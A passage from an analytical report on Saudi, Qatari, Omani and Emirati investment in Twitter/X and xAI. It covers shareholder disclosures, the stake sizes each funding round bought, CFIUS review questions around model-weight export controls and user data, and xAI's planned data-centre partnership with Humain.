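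Saudi Arabia had already obtained user data from inside the company. In 2019 federal prosecutors alleged that it had recruited Twitter employees to spy on users. In August 2022 a jury convicted one of them, former manager Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He had accessed confidential user data in exchange for payments from Saudi agents, which he concealed.

The conviction is good evidence that people working for the Saudi state wanted Twitter's data and would pay for it. But they got it from employees, in 2014 and 2015, without needing a shareholder's help. Kingdom Holding already owned Twitter stock then, but neither Murphy's letter nor the Post's article linked the company or the prince to the scheme. The case therefore supports the critics' claims about Saudi Arabia's motives more than their claims about the danger of share ownership.

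Murphy did not explain how the royal family's money would give the Saudi government influence. Legally, the prince himself owned most of the stake. But Saudi authorities had detained him for almost three months from November 2017, in what they called an anti-corruption campaign, and PIF had just bought part of his company. The government had ways to pressure him, though there is no public evidence that it did so over Twitter.

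The main reply to the critics was that the Saudi stake was not new. Axios pointed out that Kingdom Holding had invested in 2011, when CFIUS could not review minority stakes that gave the investor no control. Alwaleed's holding did not grow much, if at all, in 2022, and he gained no control over the company. His votes probably mattered less than before, because Twitter had gone from a listed company with no majority owner to a private one that Musk controlled.

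This reply is more convincing about voting power than about information. A listed company publishes its accounts, so a large shareholder has little formal advantage over the public. Trading in Twitter's shares stopped on 28 October 2022, and the company planned to end its public reporting. From then on, an investor with a private right to see the accounts had information that outsiders did not. CFIUS can also review an existing stake when the investor gains new rights, so Alwaleed's long history as a shareholder did not by itself exempt the 2022 exchange from review.

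### The list of owners

The names of X's shareholders became public through a lawsuit in which former Twitter employees sued the company for failing to pay arbitration costs. The court's rules required X to disclose who had a financial interest in the case. X first named only its parent company and stated that no publicly held corporation owned 10% or more of either. When the employees asked for more, X filed a full list under seal.

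The journalist Jacob Silverman asked the court to unseal the list of X Corp.'s owners, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Tech journalist, represented by RCFP attorneys, forces disclosure of X Corp.’s investors*. X's lawyers argued that the company routinely kept its owners' identities confidential, Fortune (2024) reported. Judge Susan Illston found that they had offered "little more than conjecture" and unsealed the list in August 2024. X appealed, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case a year later because the list had already spread online.

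*Elon Musk was just forced to reveal who really owns X* (Pringle, 2024) reprinted the full list, which has nearly 100 entries. Alwaleed appears twice and Kingdom Holding once, so the Saudi holders had kept at least some of their shares after the takeover. Neither QIA nor Qatar Holding appears under its own name. Q Tetris Holding LLC may be the Qatari vehicle, but the list does not identify its owner. VYC25 Limited is probably connected to Vy Capital, judging by its name. The list does not include PIF or any state fund from Oman or the UAE by name.

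X did not disclose the size of anyone's stake or what rights came with it. Its earlier statement about publicly held corporations implies that Kingdom Holding, whose shares trade in Riyadh, owned less than 10% of X. Since a state can invest through a company with an unfamiliar name, X may have had more Gulf owners than can be identified from the list. Gulf owners who still held their shares in March 2025 became shareholders in xAI.

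## May 2024 to March 2025: Gulf funds buy into xAI, and X shares become xAI shares

xAI raised $12 billion in 2024, in two rounds of $6 billion each, and Gulf investors bought shares in both. In March 2025 it absorbed X, so the Saudi and Qatari money that had helped to buy Twitter became an investment in an AI lab as well. Of the main Gulf investors, only Kingdom Holding has published what it paid, because its shares trade in Riyadh and it reports large purchases to the exchange.

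### The two rounds of 2024

xAI announced its Series B round on 26 May 2024. It named Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding as separate investors, and Musk wrote that the company had a value of $18 billion before the new money came in, as Fortune reported. Kingdom Holding paid $400 million. The prince's personal payment is not public. Another listed Saudi company, Al Moammar Information Systems, invested about $1 million through a small AI fund of its own, according to EnterpriseAM.

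xAI closed its Series C on 23 December 2024. Kingdom Holding paid another $400 million from its own funds, according to Argaam's summary of its stock-exchange disclosure, *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024). QIA, OIA and MGX appeared on xAI's list of investors for the first time. Nagraj noted that OIA confirmed it had bought a stake but did not disclose the size or price. QIA and MGX have not disclosed what they paid either.

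It is unclear how these three funds got into the round. China Daily (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that only investors from xAI's previous round could join Series C, but xAI had not named QIA, OIA or MGX among its Series B investors. They may have invested in May without an announcement, or xAI may have made exceptions for them. Musk was already courting Gulf money in November, when he told a meeting of sovereign funds in Muscat that a partnership between xAI and the Gulf countries was "an excellent idea", according to Inc. Arabia.

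### What the known sums bought

Kingdom Holding told the exchange what it paid but not what percentage of xAI it received, so any percentage has to be calculated, usually by dividing the payment by the company's value after the round. For Series B, that value was $18 billion plus $6 billion in new money, or $24 billion.

The Series C figure is less certain. Kingdom Holding Company's *Annual Report 2024* gives xAI's value as $45 billion before the new money and $51 billion after it, but a note to the accounts gives the round's valuation as $45 billion without making that distinction. Kingdom Holding also uses $25 billion for Series B, slightly more than Musk's figures imply. The table shows the result both ways.

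| Holding | Sum | Share, using $24bn and $51bn | Share, using $25bn and $45bn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kingdom Holding, Series B purchase | $400m | 0.4 ÷ 24 = 1.7% | 0.4 ÷ 25 = 1.6% |
| Kingdom Holding, Series C purchase | $400m | 0.4 ÷ 51 = 0.8% | 0.4 ÷ 45 = 0.9% |
| Kingdom Holding, total after Series C | Worth $1.12bn | 1.12 ÷ 51 = 2.2% | 1.12 ÷ 45 = 2.5% |
| Al Moammar, 2024 | About $1m | 0.001 ÷ 24 = 0.004% | 0.001 ÷ 25 = 0.004% |
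| Prince Alwaleed, Series B | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| QIA, OIA and MGX, Series C | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

The new shares sold in Series C diluted Kingdom Holding's first purchase, so its total percentage stake is smaller than the two purchased stakes combined. The $1.12 billion figure is the company's own valuation. Kingdom Holding Company (2024) calculated that xAI's value had risen by 80% since Series B, which made the first $400 million investment worth $720 million. The second $400 million brought the total to $1.12 billion.

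Kingdom Holding therefore owned about 2.2% of xAI at the end of 2024. PIF owned 16.8% of Kingdom Holding, which gave the Saudi state an indirect economic interest of about 0.4% in xAI. PIF has a representative on Kingdom Holding's board, Abdulmajeed Alhagbani, who heads the fund's securities investments. He can take part in the company's decisions about its xAI stake, but his seat gives PIF no rights in xAI itself.

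The other three funds, QIA, OIA and MGX, together cannot have bought more than about 11% of xAI (5.6 ÷ 51) in the Series C, because $5.6 billion of the round remained after Kingdom Holding's $400 million. Their combined stake from the round must be well below that, because xAI named ten other investors, including BlackRock, Fidelity and Nvidia. If all 14 named investors had paid the same amount, each would have put in about $430 million and received roughly 0.8%. Nobody has said that they did, but the calculation gives a sense of scale.

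### X shares become xAI shares

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had acquired X in an all-stock deal. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). Jackson (2025) explained in *Elon Musk’s xAI Acquires X in $45B Deal to 'Unlock Immense Potential'* that X's investors would be paid in xAI shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that X and the original AI company, X.AI Corp., both became wholly owned subsidiaries of a new parent through an exchange of shares.

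Musk's announcement gave the value of each company but not the number of new shares for each old one. At his values, the owners of X would receive 29% of the combined company (33 ÷ 113) and the owners of xAI 71%. However, X already owned about 25% of xAI, which Musk had granted it in return for access to X's data, according to Maginative's *Musk Combines xAI and X in Mega Merger Valued Over $110 Billion*. If X's $33 billion included that stake, adding the two values counts it twice, and $113 billion is too high. The percentages below use $113 billion, so they may be slightly too low.

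Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer and seller had bargained over the prices. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters it was no coincidence that X's $45 billion price was $1 billion more than Musk had paid for Twitter. Kingdom Holding's accounts give the valuation some support. At the end of 2024, Kingdom valued its shares in an unnamed social media company, evidently X, at $262.7 million, almost exactly their worth in the 2022 takeover. It justified this figure by noting that the company's majority shareholder had recently invested another $150 million at about the same price and had offered to buy out minority investors on those terms. That shareholder was presumably Musk, so this evidence is not independent of him either.

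The Gulf holders of X exchanged shares in a social network for shares in a combined company whose value lay mostly in AI. If they had sold nothing and their stakes were still worth what they had put in, the prince and Kingdom Holding's X shares became about 1.7% of the new company ($1.89 billion ÷ $113 billion). Qatar's $375 million became about 0.3%, on top of whatever QIA had bought in Series C.

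Prince Alwaleed said he had asked for the merger. According to Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, he also said that his companies were the second-largest investors in both X and xAI, and that he expected their investments to be worth $4 billion to $5 billion after the deal. That would be 3.5% to 4.4% of $113 billion. An unnamed xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk had not asked investors for approval.

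The prince's estimate appears to combine his personal shares with Kingdom Holding's. Kingdom Holding's shares were probably worth about $2 billion, or 1.8% of the combined company. Its 2.2% stake in xAI was worth $1.76 billion at an $80 billion valuation, and its X shares add $0.26 billion. The prince's personal X shares, worth $1.63 billion in 2022, bring the total to about $3.65 billion. His undisclosed Series B purchase could account for some or all of the rest of his estimate.

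Kingdom Holding Company's *Integrated Annual Report 2025* values its stake at $4.5 billion in an xAI worth $250 billion, which is also 1.8%. This sum seems to include the former X shares. Kingdom Holding had carried its xAI and X shares at a combined 5.2 billion riyals at the end of 2024, and Kingdom Holding Company (2026) reported an increase of 11.6 billion riyals, for a total of 16.8 billion riyals, or $4.5 billion. xAI sold more shares after the merger, which should have diluted the stake, so it is a little surprising that the two percentages match.

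The annual report gives Kingdom Holding's total investment in xAI as about $900 million in one place and $800 million in another. A further $100 million investment in 2025 is unlikely to explain the difference, because the accounts show only about $29 million of additions that year in the whole category of investments that includes xAI.

Press reports often give a higher figure because they include the prince's personal stake. In December 2025, Kingdom Holding valued the combined investment at $7.5 billion, according to MEED's *Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding gain from largest ever acquisition*. Subtracting Kingdom Holding's $4.5 billion leaves about $3 billion for the prince.

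### Could a Gulf investor have controlled xAI?

The Gulf buyers were foreign persons under the CFIUS rules, but they do not appear to have controlled either company. According to SpaceX, Musk held a majority of the votes in both X and xAI throughout this period. No Gulf investor is known to have held more than a few percent, and there is no public sign that xAI gave any of them a veto that could amount to control.

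There is no public evidence that the Gulf investors had agreed to act together. Kingdom Holding and QIA do have business ties through QIA's hotel company, Katara Hospitality, which is a minority partner in one of Kingdom Holding's subsidiaries and had lent it about $136 million by the end of 2024. This shared hotel investment does not establish an agreement about xAI, and the two investors' combined known holdings were far too small to outvote Musk.

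CFIUS would therefore probably have had to treat these purchases as non-controlling minority stakes, which it could review only if xAI was a TID US business. Whether xAI qualified depended on its technology and its users' data.

### Did xAI make a critical technology?

The Commerce Control List is the most important list for software among those that define critical technologies for CFIUS. It is the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods and technology that may need an export licence. CFIUS counts an item on it as a critical technology if Commerce controls the item for certain reasons, including national security and regional stability.

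Model weights were not on the list of critical technologies throughout 2024. The advanced Nvidia chips in xAI's Memphis supercomputer were on it, but xAI only used them, and using a critical technology does not make a company a TID US business. xAI's models alone therefore did not make it a TID US business when its Series B and Series C rounds closed.

That changed three weeks after Series C. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned the export of AI chips. It also created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of some of the most powerful AI models. The entry covered a model if it met two conditions:

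- The developer had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- The weights were closed, meaning that the developer had not published them for anyone to download.

Commerce controlled these weights for reasons of regional stability, so the entry also made them a critical technology for CFIUS. Exporting them to most of the world would require a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception, but none of the 18 was in the Gulf. A lab that wanted to send its weights to a fund in Doha or Riyadh would have had to apply for a licence, and Commerce planned to refuse most such applications.

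The entry did not cover xAI's first model, Grok-1, because xAI had published its weights in March 2024. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was closed. xAI did not publish how much computing it had used to train Grok 3, but outside estimates put it at several times 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, the entry covered Grok 3, and xAI was developing a critical technology when it merged with X on 28 March.

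Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's requirements, including the licence requirement for weights. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. No exporter ever had to obtain a licence for weights, although they had been on the control list for four months.

This sequence matters for the X merger because the duty to file with CFIUS can depend on whether a technology needs an export licence. If a Saudi or Qatari holder of X received such rights in the new parent company on 28 March, the duty to file probably did not apply. Grok 3's weights were on the control list by then, which suggests that the company was a TID US business, but exporting them did not yet require a licence. CFIUS could still have chosen to review the deal.

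The May 2025 announcement did not itself remove weights from the list. Commerce said it would publish a formal repeal and write a replacement rule, but it had done neither by the end of 2025. If it has still done neither by December 2026, the entry remains in the regulations but Commerce does not enforce it. A lab can then send closed weights abroad without a licence under this entry, although other rules still restrict dealings with sanctioned countries, listed companies and military users.

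CFIUS's definition of critical technologies depends on what is on the control list, not on what Commerce enforces. On a literal reading, a lab with closed weights above the threshold would remain a TID US business until Commerce formally deletes the unenforced entry. An investor's lawyer could argue that a control the government has chosen not to enforce should not count. No public CFIUS decision resolves this question.

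Whatever happened to the rule on weights, the merged company could also have qualified as a critical-technology business if X had developed encryption software on the control list. The list covers some encryption software, though not most mass-market products, and X had offered encrypted private messages since 2023.

### Did xAI hold sensitive personal data?

It is doubtful that xAI qualified under the CFIUS rules on sensitive personal data before the merger. During 2024 people used Grok mainly through X, so X held most of the information about them. xAI launched separate Grok apps in January 2025. The CFIUS category for private messages covers communications between users of a service, and a chatbot conversation does not obviously fit because it has only one user. Identifiable health data is a separate category, and people do tell chatbots about their illnesses. xAI could have qualified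 under that category if it had collected such data on more than a million people, or planned to as part of its main business.

When xAI acquired X, it gained one of the world's largest collections of user data. *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025), by Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised Musk and both companies, reports that X has more than 600 million active users. Most of them live outside the United States, but X would pass the threshold of one million people if it held the relevant data on one American for every 600 users worldwide.

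The data must also be of a listed kind, so size alone does not settle the question. Public posts are not on the list, and private messages count only if carrying messages between users is "a primary purpose" of the service. The wording allows a service to have more than one primary purpose, so messaging could qualify even if people use X mainly to read and publish posts. Musk had also added voice and video calls in 2023 as part of his plan to turn X into an "everything app". Someone defending the investors could still argue that direct messages are an extra.

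Location data is a simpler basis because it counts regardless of the service's purpose. X's mobile app can collect a user's precise location with permission. Facial or voice templates are another listed kind of data, and X changed its privacy policy in 2023 so that it could collect biometric information with the user's consent. X has not published how many Americans it holds each type of data on, but with an American audience in the tens of millions, it would be surprising if the location data alone covered fewer than a million.

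From 28 March 2025, xAI was therefore very probably a TID US business because of X's data, regardless of what happened to the export rule. X had most likely been one before the merger. After it, a Gulf investor's board or observer right in the new parent company would cover both the social network's data and the AI lab.

Which shareholder rights matter depends on why xAI had TID status. If it qualified only because of personal data, a Gulf shareholder's investment would be covered if it came with an observer seat or a right to be consulted on how the company protects or uses that data. Access to unpublished details of Grok's training would not be enough alone, though it could have counted if Grok's weights were a critical technology at the time.

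### What only the side agreements can settle

Whether CFIUS had jurisdiction over any of these purchases depends on what rights came with the shares. xAI has not published its agreements with QIA, OIA, MGX, Kingdom Holding or the prince, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these investors could send someone to board meetings, ask for technical information or give advice on the use of personal data. These rights cannot be inferred from the size of the investment, because a $400 million investor may have only ordinary shares while a smaller one has a board observer.

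Kingdom Holding's accounts suggest that it had no seat on xAI's board. International accounting standards require a company to use the equity method for an investment over which it has significant influence, and a board seat is one of the usual signs of such influence. Kingdom Holding uses this method for its stake in the French hotel group Accor. It owns only 6.8% of Accor, but one of its directors sits on Accor's board. It records xAI as an ordinary shareholding, though an observer seat or a right to information would not necessarily have changed the accounting.

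Kingdom Holding also describes its general strategy as "active engagement with portfolio companies", which fits poorly with a claim to be a purely passive investor. But it says its involvement in AI companies depends on the size of each stake and the governance rights attached, and it lists no such rights in xAI. If it had none, its stake would fall outside CFIUS's power over minority investments, however closely the prince followed the business.

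The Washington Post had reported that Twitter's largest investors had special information rights. If they did, those rights may have lapsed when the merger made X a subsidiary, or Musk may have replaced them with rights in the new parent. If he replaced them, an investor who had negotiated access to a social network's financial accounts could have gained access to an AI lab's without paying more.

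## 2025 to January 2026: easier access, larger investments and a data centre in Saudi Arabia

In February 2025, five weeks before xAI acquired X, President Trump promised to make it easier for friendly foreign investors to invest in American technology companies. Over the next year Gulf investors put more money into xAI, and one of them, Saudi Arabia's Humain, also agreed to build a data centre with the company.

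### A fast track with a condition about China

Trump wrote in the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum to his cabinet, that investment from allies served the national interest and that some of them had "tremendous sovereign wealth funds". He ordered a fast-track process for allied investment in advanced technology. In return, investors would have to show "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries, and those on the fast track would have to avoid partnering with them. He listed the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela.

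This condition is awkward for Gulf funds, which invest in both China and the United States. Trump also warned that China often works through partner companies or investment funds in third countries, though he did not name any.

He welcomed passive investment from every country but defined it narrowly. Under the memorandum, a passive stake carries no votes, no board or governance rights, no influence over management and no access to non-public technology. The CFIUS rules are looser on one point, because they let a passive investor vote its shares.

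The memorandum did not change the legal tests for control, covered investments and mandatory filings, and these were the same when xAI closed its Series E round in January 2026 as they had been at Series C.

### The programme for known investors

The Treasury Department announced the fast track in May 2025, just before Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Announces Fast Track Pilot Program for Foreign Investors*. Treasury calls it the Known Investor Program. In *Reflections on CFIUS and US National Security and Foreign Investment Regulation* (2025), the law firm Covington expected the sovereign wealth funds of American allies to be among the likely participants.

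An investor in the programme answers a long questionnaire about its owners, managers and government ties before it has a deal to file. When it later files one, CFIUS already has much of the information it would otherwise have to request. The programme does not guarantee approval. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that CFIUS would still have to assess the American company in each deal. A known investor buying into an AI lab could therefore face a long review because of what the lab does.

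Treasury published draft entry criteria in February 2026, in the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Under the main ones, an investor would qualify only if:

- it had submitted at least three separate deals to CFIUS in the past three years, and CFIUS had cleared at least one of them or had reached no conclusion on a declaration;
- it expected to submit another within 12 months;
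- CFIUS had not notified it in the past five years of a material misstatement or a serious breach of conditions;
- no adversary government, and nobody on certain US restricted lists, owned more than 10% of it or could appoint one of its directors;
- it did not knowingly use equipment from companies on some of those lists.

The last of these could be a problem in the Gulf. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is on one of the lists and sells widely there, so even Huawei network equipment in an investor's offices could disqualify the investor. But none of the 15 draft criteria excludes an investor for owning shares in Chinese companies. The draft is more lenient here than Trump's memorandum suggested, although CFIUS could still ask about such holdings in the questionnaire.

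Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria do not limit the programme to named countries. Whether a Gulf fund could join would depend largely on how often it files with CFIUS. Emirati investors made 52 filings across 2024 and 2025, while Saudi investors made 14, Qatari investors five and Omani investors none.

An active Emirati fund could probably meet the filing test, though MGX has existed only since March 2024 and may not have filed three deals itself. QIA could meet the test only if it made most of Qatar's filings or filed more in 2026. OIA would fail it unless OIA has filed several deals since the end of 2025 or CFIUS counted its filings under another country. Humain is also new, but PIF could apply and include Humain as a company it controls.

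Nobody can yet apply under final rules. Since May 2025, CFIUS has been running a pilot with a small group of frequent filers from different countries, whose names it keeps confidential. QIA or an Abu Dhabi fund could be among them. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Treasury official expected the full programme to start the following year.

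The programme would do little for the Gulf stakes in xAI. CFIUS states on its website that neither the pilot nor the full programme changes which deals it can review. A fund that buys a small stake without special rights has nothing to file, so it gains nothing from a faster review. Only investors who want a board seat, technical information or control would benefit. CFIUS already approves more than 90% of the deals it reviews, according to the Treasury Department, and about 70% of them in the first phase.

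### Chips for the Gulf

Trump's trip in May 2025 also brought agreements to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia with American AI chips. The Biden administration had restricted such exports, partly because it feared that China would get the chips.

The main company involved in the UAE was G42, a founding partner of MGX. It planned a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the first AI lab to sign up was xAI's rival OpenAI. The main company in Saudi Arabia was Humain, which PIF had just launched. Nvidia said Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, beginning with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). AMD, Nvidia's competitor, announced a plan with Humain for up to another 500 megawatts.

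These agreements did not remove the need for export licences. By September 2026, however, Washington had moved the UAE into a more trusted export category, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 unless it changes its structure. Saudi Arabia did not have that status, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Humain therefore still needed licences for its chips, including any it bought for a project with xAI.

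### The rounds of September 2025 and January 2026

In September 2025 xAI raised more than $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025). An unnamed person familiar with the deal said the investors included QIA and Prince Alwaleed, who invested through Kingdom Holding.

Kingdom Holding's accounts show about $29 million of additions in 2025, so a large purchase is unlikely. If the unnamed person was right that the prince took part, he most likely used his own money, or Kingdom Holding's purchase was very small. QIA publishes no comparable accounts, and the same person is the only source for its part in the September round. However, xAI had named QIA as an investor in Series C and did so again in Series E.

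xAI announced Series E on 6 January 2026. It had aimed to raise $15 billion and raised $20 billion. xAI listed QIA and MGX beside financial firms such as Fidelity, and put Nvidia and Cisco in a separate group of "strategic investors". It said it would spend the money on data centres, products and research, and that it was already training Grok 5. QIA and MGX were thus helping to pay for the next frontier model, but neither they nor xAI disclosed how much they had put in.

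xAI did not publish a valuation either. Press reports put it at about $230 billion, more than four times the Series C figure. At that price, the $400 million that had bought Kingdom Holding 0.8% of the company in December 2024 would have bought less than 0.2%.

Humain is the only Gulf investor in Series E known to have disclosed its payment, which was $3 billion. The table shows what Humain received for that money, alongside the other known figures.

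| Holding or round | Sum | Company value used | Share of xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2025 round, all investors | Just over $10bn | $200bn | 10 ÷ 200 = about 5% |
| Series E, all investors | $20bn | $230bn | 20 ÷ 230 = 8.7% at most |
| Humain, Series E | $3bn | $230bn | 3 ÷ 230 = 1.3% |
| Humain, if $230bn excludes the new money | $3bn | $250bn | 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2% |
| Kingdom Holding, from its 2025 annual report | Worth $4.5bn | $250bn | 4.5 ÷ 250 = 1.8% |
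| QIA and MGX, Series E | Not disclosed | $230bn | Unknown |

The Series E total is a maximum because some of the $20 billion may have been debt. Humain invested $3 billion in the round, so the other investors put in at most $17 billion, for no more than 7.4% of the company. They included QIA, MGX and at least six others.

### How significant was Humain's stake?

HUMAIN said that the purchase had made it a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. That is fair in dollar terms, since few investors can put $3 billion into a company and HUMAIN supplied 15% of the money in the round.

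Humain's 1.3% stake was small. At a valuation of $230 billion, a 10% stake, the most an investor can hold under the CFIUS exemption for passive stakes, would have cost about $23 billion. A 25% stake, the level at which a state-owned buyer must file with CFIUS, would have cost about $57.5 billion. Accountants usually presume that a shareholder has significant influence at 20% of the votes, which would have cost about $46 billion. Humain's stake was also smaller than Kingdom Holding's and a fraction of Musk's.

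Humain's purchase made the Saudi state a much larger investor in xAI. PIF owned Humain outright at the time, so the state's interest through Humain was the full 1.3%. Its indirect interest through Kingdom Holding was only about 0.3% (16.8% of 1.8%).

"Significant" could also refer to rights that came with the shares, but Humain did not announce any, such as a board observer, a veto or access to technical information. xAI had only one director at the end of January 2026, so Humain had no board seat. Humain's stake became SpaceX shares soon afterwards.

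Whether Humain and xAI had to file with CFIUS depends on these undisclosed rights. The 25% trigger clearly did not apply. But Commerce had neither enforced nor repealed the export control on closed model weights, so on paper a large Grok model needed a licence to go to Saudi Arabia. Read literally, the rules therefore required a filing if Humain was given an observer seat or access to technical information about such a model.

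### The plan for 500 megawatts and a national Grok

Humain was already xAI's business partner when Series E closed. At an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, Musk announced that xAI would build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was beside him, and Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman were due to address the forum, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

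The plan has two parts. Under the first, HUMAIN and xAI would design, build and operate a network of data centres, with a main site of at least 500 megawatts (HUMAIN 2025). This would be xAI's first large computing project outside the United States. It would have exceeded the total capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centres in early 2026, which was 467 megawatts according to official figures that Hancock cites.

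The second part is a nationwide deployment of Grok. Humain would build the model into HUMAIN ONE, its platform for AI agents, for use by government and business. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) promised a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private body in the kingdom. It also described the agreement as one with both Saudi Arabia and Humain, whereas Humain's announcement named only the two companies. If xAI's version is accurate, the state is a direct party to the deal as well as Humain's owner.

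xAI and Humain both called the deal a framework agreement. Framework agreements usually set out what the parties intend and leave prices, ownership and duties to later contracts. Neither company has published any such contracts.

#### Who would own the site and the chips

Neither company has said who would own the land, the buildings or the chips. Humain's phrase "jointly develop" could mean a joint venture in which each partner owns a share. It could equally mean a building that Humain owns and xAI rents, with either company owning the chips.

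The best evidence of who would own the chips covers only the first group of machines. HUMAIN (2025) described xAI as its partner in launching a cluster of about 18,000 GB300 chips, evidently the ones Humain had planned with Nvidia in May, before the xAI agreement. This suggests that Humain would own those chips and xAI would use them, though the two companies could have agreed something else. The full site would need many times more chips, and their ownership may be different.

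#### Which export licences it needs

Exporting advanced Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia requires a US licence. The requirement depends mainly on the destination, so it would apply even if xAI owned the chips. The New York Times reported that doubts over Saudi access to American chips had delayed the xAI agreement, according to Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*.

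Startup Scene's *xAI & Humain to Build Large-Scale GPU Data Centre Network in KSA* noted that the announcement coincided with US approval for exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. The Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The department has not published the detailed conditions.

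The number of chips Commerce allowed in November 2025 was enough for the first cluster but not for the main site. Humain's more recent plans imply between 2.3 and 3.3 kilowatts of capacity per chip, depending on the model. At those rates, 18,000 chips would need roughly 40 to 60 megawatts, and 500 megawatts could supply about 150,000 to 215,000 chips. To use all 500 megawatts, Humain would need approval for at least four times as many chips as Commerce had allowed. Commerce could therefore slow or stop the project by refusing further licences, whatever xAI and Humain had agreed.

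#### Where the model weights would be

Neither company has said where it would keep Grok's weights. Under the nationwide deployment, every copy could stay in the United States while Saudi users reached Grok over the internet.

The plans for the data centre suggest that copies of Grok's weights would be held in Saudi Arabia. Humain said that the first cluster would help to train future Grok models and run finished ones for users. A computer that runs a model needs all or part of the model's weights in its memory. Training there would involve still more sensitive material, such as xAI's training software and unfinished versions of the model.

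This would not automatically give Humain a copy of the weights. xAI could encrypt them, use chips that keep data encrypted during processing, and limit administrative access to its own staff. But whoever controls the building can tamper with the machines more easily than a shareholder in another country can. The security arrangements would therefore matter more than the size of Humain's stake. Commerce's conditions on the chips may cover some of these arrangements.

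#### What exists by December 2026

There is no public evidence that xAI and Humain have started building the 500-megawatt site. They did not reveal its location when they announced the plan (Oladimeji, 2025, *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*), and no later announcement is known to have named one. Neither company has said that xAI is using the first 18,000 chips.

In a separate project, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt data centre campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Neither company is known to have linked that campus to xAI.

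In October 2026 Humain announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips. It intended to install the first 14 megawatts from the end of 2026 and the rest in 2027. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), the new capacity includes 50 megawatts for an American customer that Humain did not name. The customer could be xAI, but no public record identifies it. EconoTimes noted that the 50 megawatts still depended on final agreements.

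The following month Humain signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips using about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for power connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt, as Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reported. That is 40 times the power those chips use. A site for xAI may follow, but in late 2026 most of Humain's capacity was still to come.

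War has made the region riskier for data centres. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon had to move customers' work to other regions. According to Hancock, Humain said months later that its timetable had not changed. An attack could destroy expensive chips, but xAI would not lose a model as long as it kept copies of the weights elsewhere.

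### Shareholder, landlord and customer

Humain already owned shares in xAI. If the plan goes ahead, it could also become xAI's landlord, or at least supply its buildings and power, and it would be a customer for Grok, along with much of the Saudi government.

A passive shareholder that dislikes what a company does can sell its shares or vote against it, though a vote with a 1.3% stake usually has no effect. A landlord can hold back an expansion, ask for more money when a contract ends or make it harder for the tenant's engineers to work on site. A large customer can delay an order or ask for changes to the product. For instance, a Saudi ministry might want Grok to refuse certain political questions. Landlords and customers can do these things without any votes in xAI, and a request is harder to refuse when it comes from a group that also hosts the company's computers.

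Each role can also affect the other. If Humain received xAI's private accounts as a shareholder, it would know how badly xAI needed new computing capacity when the two negotiated a price. xAI could limit this advantage by keeping the information from the Humain staff who handle the data centre, but whether it has done so is unknown.

Humain intends to combine investment and business in this way more widely. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that a planned $10 billion venture fund would back only companies that agreed to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said. He was speaking in 2026 about a different pool of money, so this does not prove that Humain attached such a condition to its xAI shares. But the sequence was similar in xAI's case, where the data-centre agreement came in November and Humain invested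 in the next funding round.

Humain's power is limited because xAI's computing capacity is overwhelmingly American. By September 2026 the combined company, now called SpaceXAI, was heading for about 1.44 million AI chips, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). The first Saudi cluster would add little more than 1% to that, and the full site only 10% to 15%. xAI could therefore probably survive losing the site, though the loss would be considerable.

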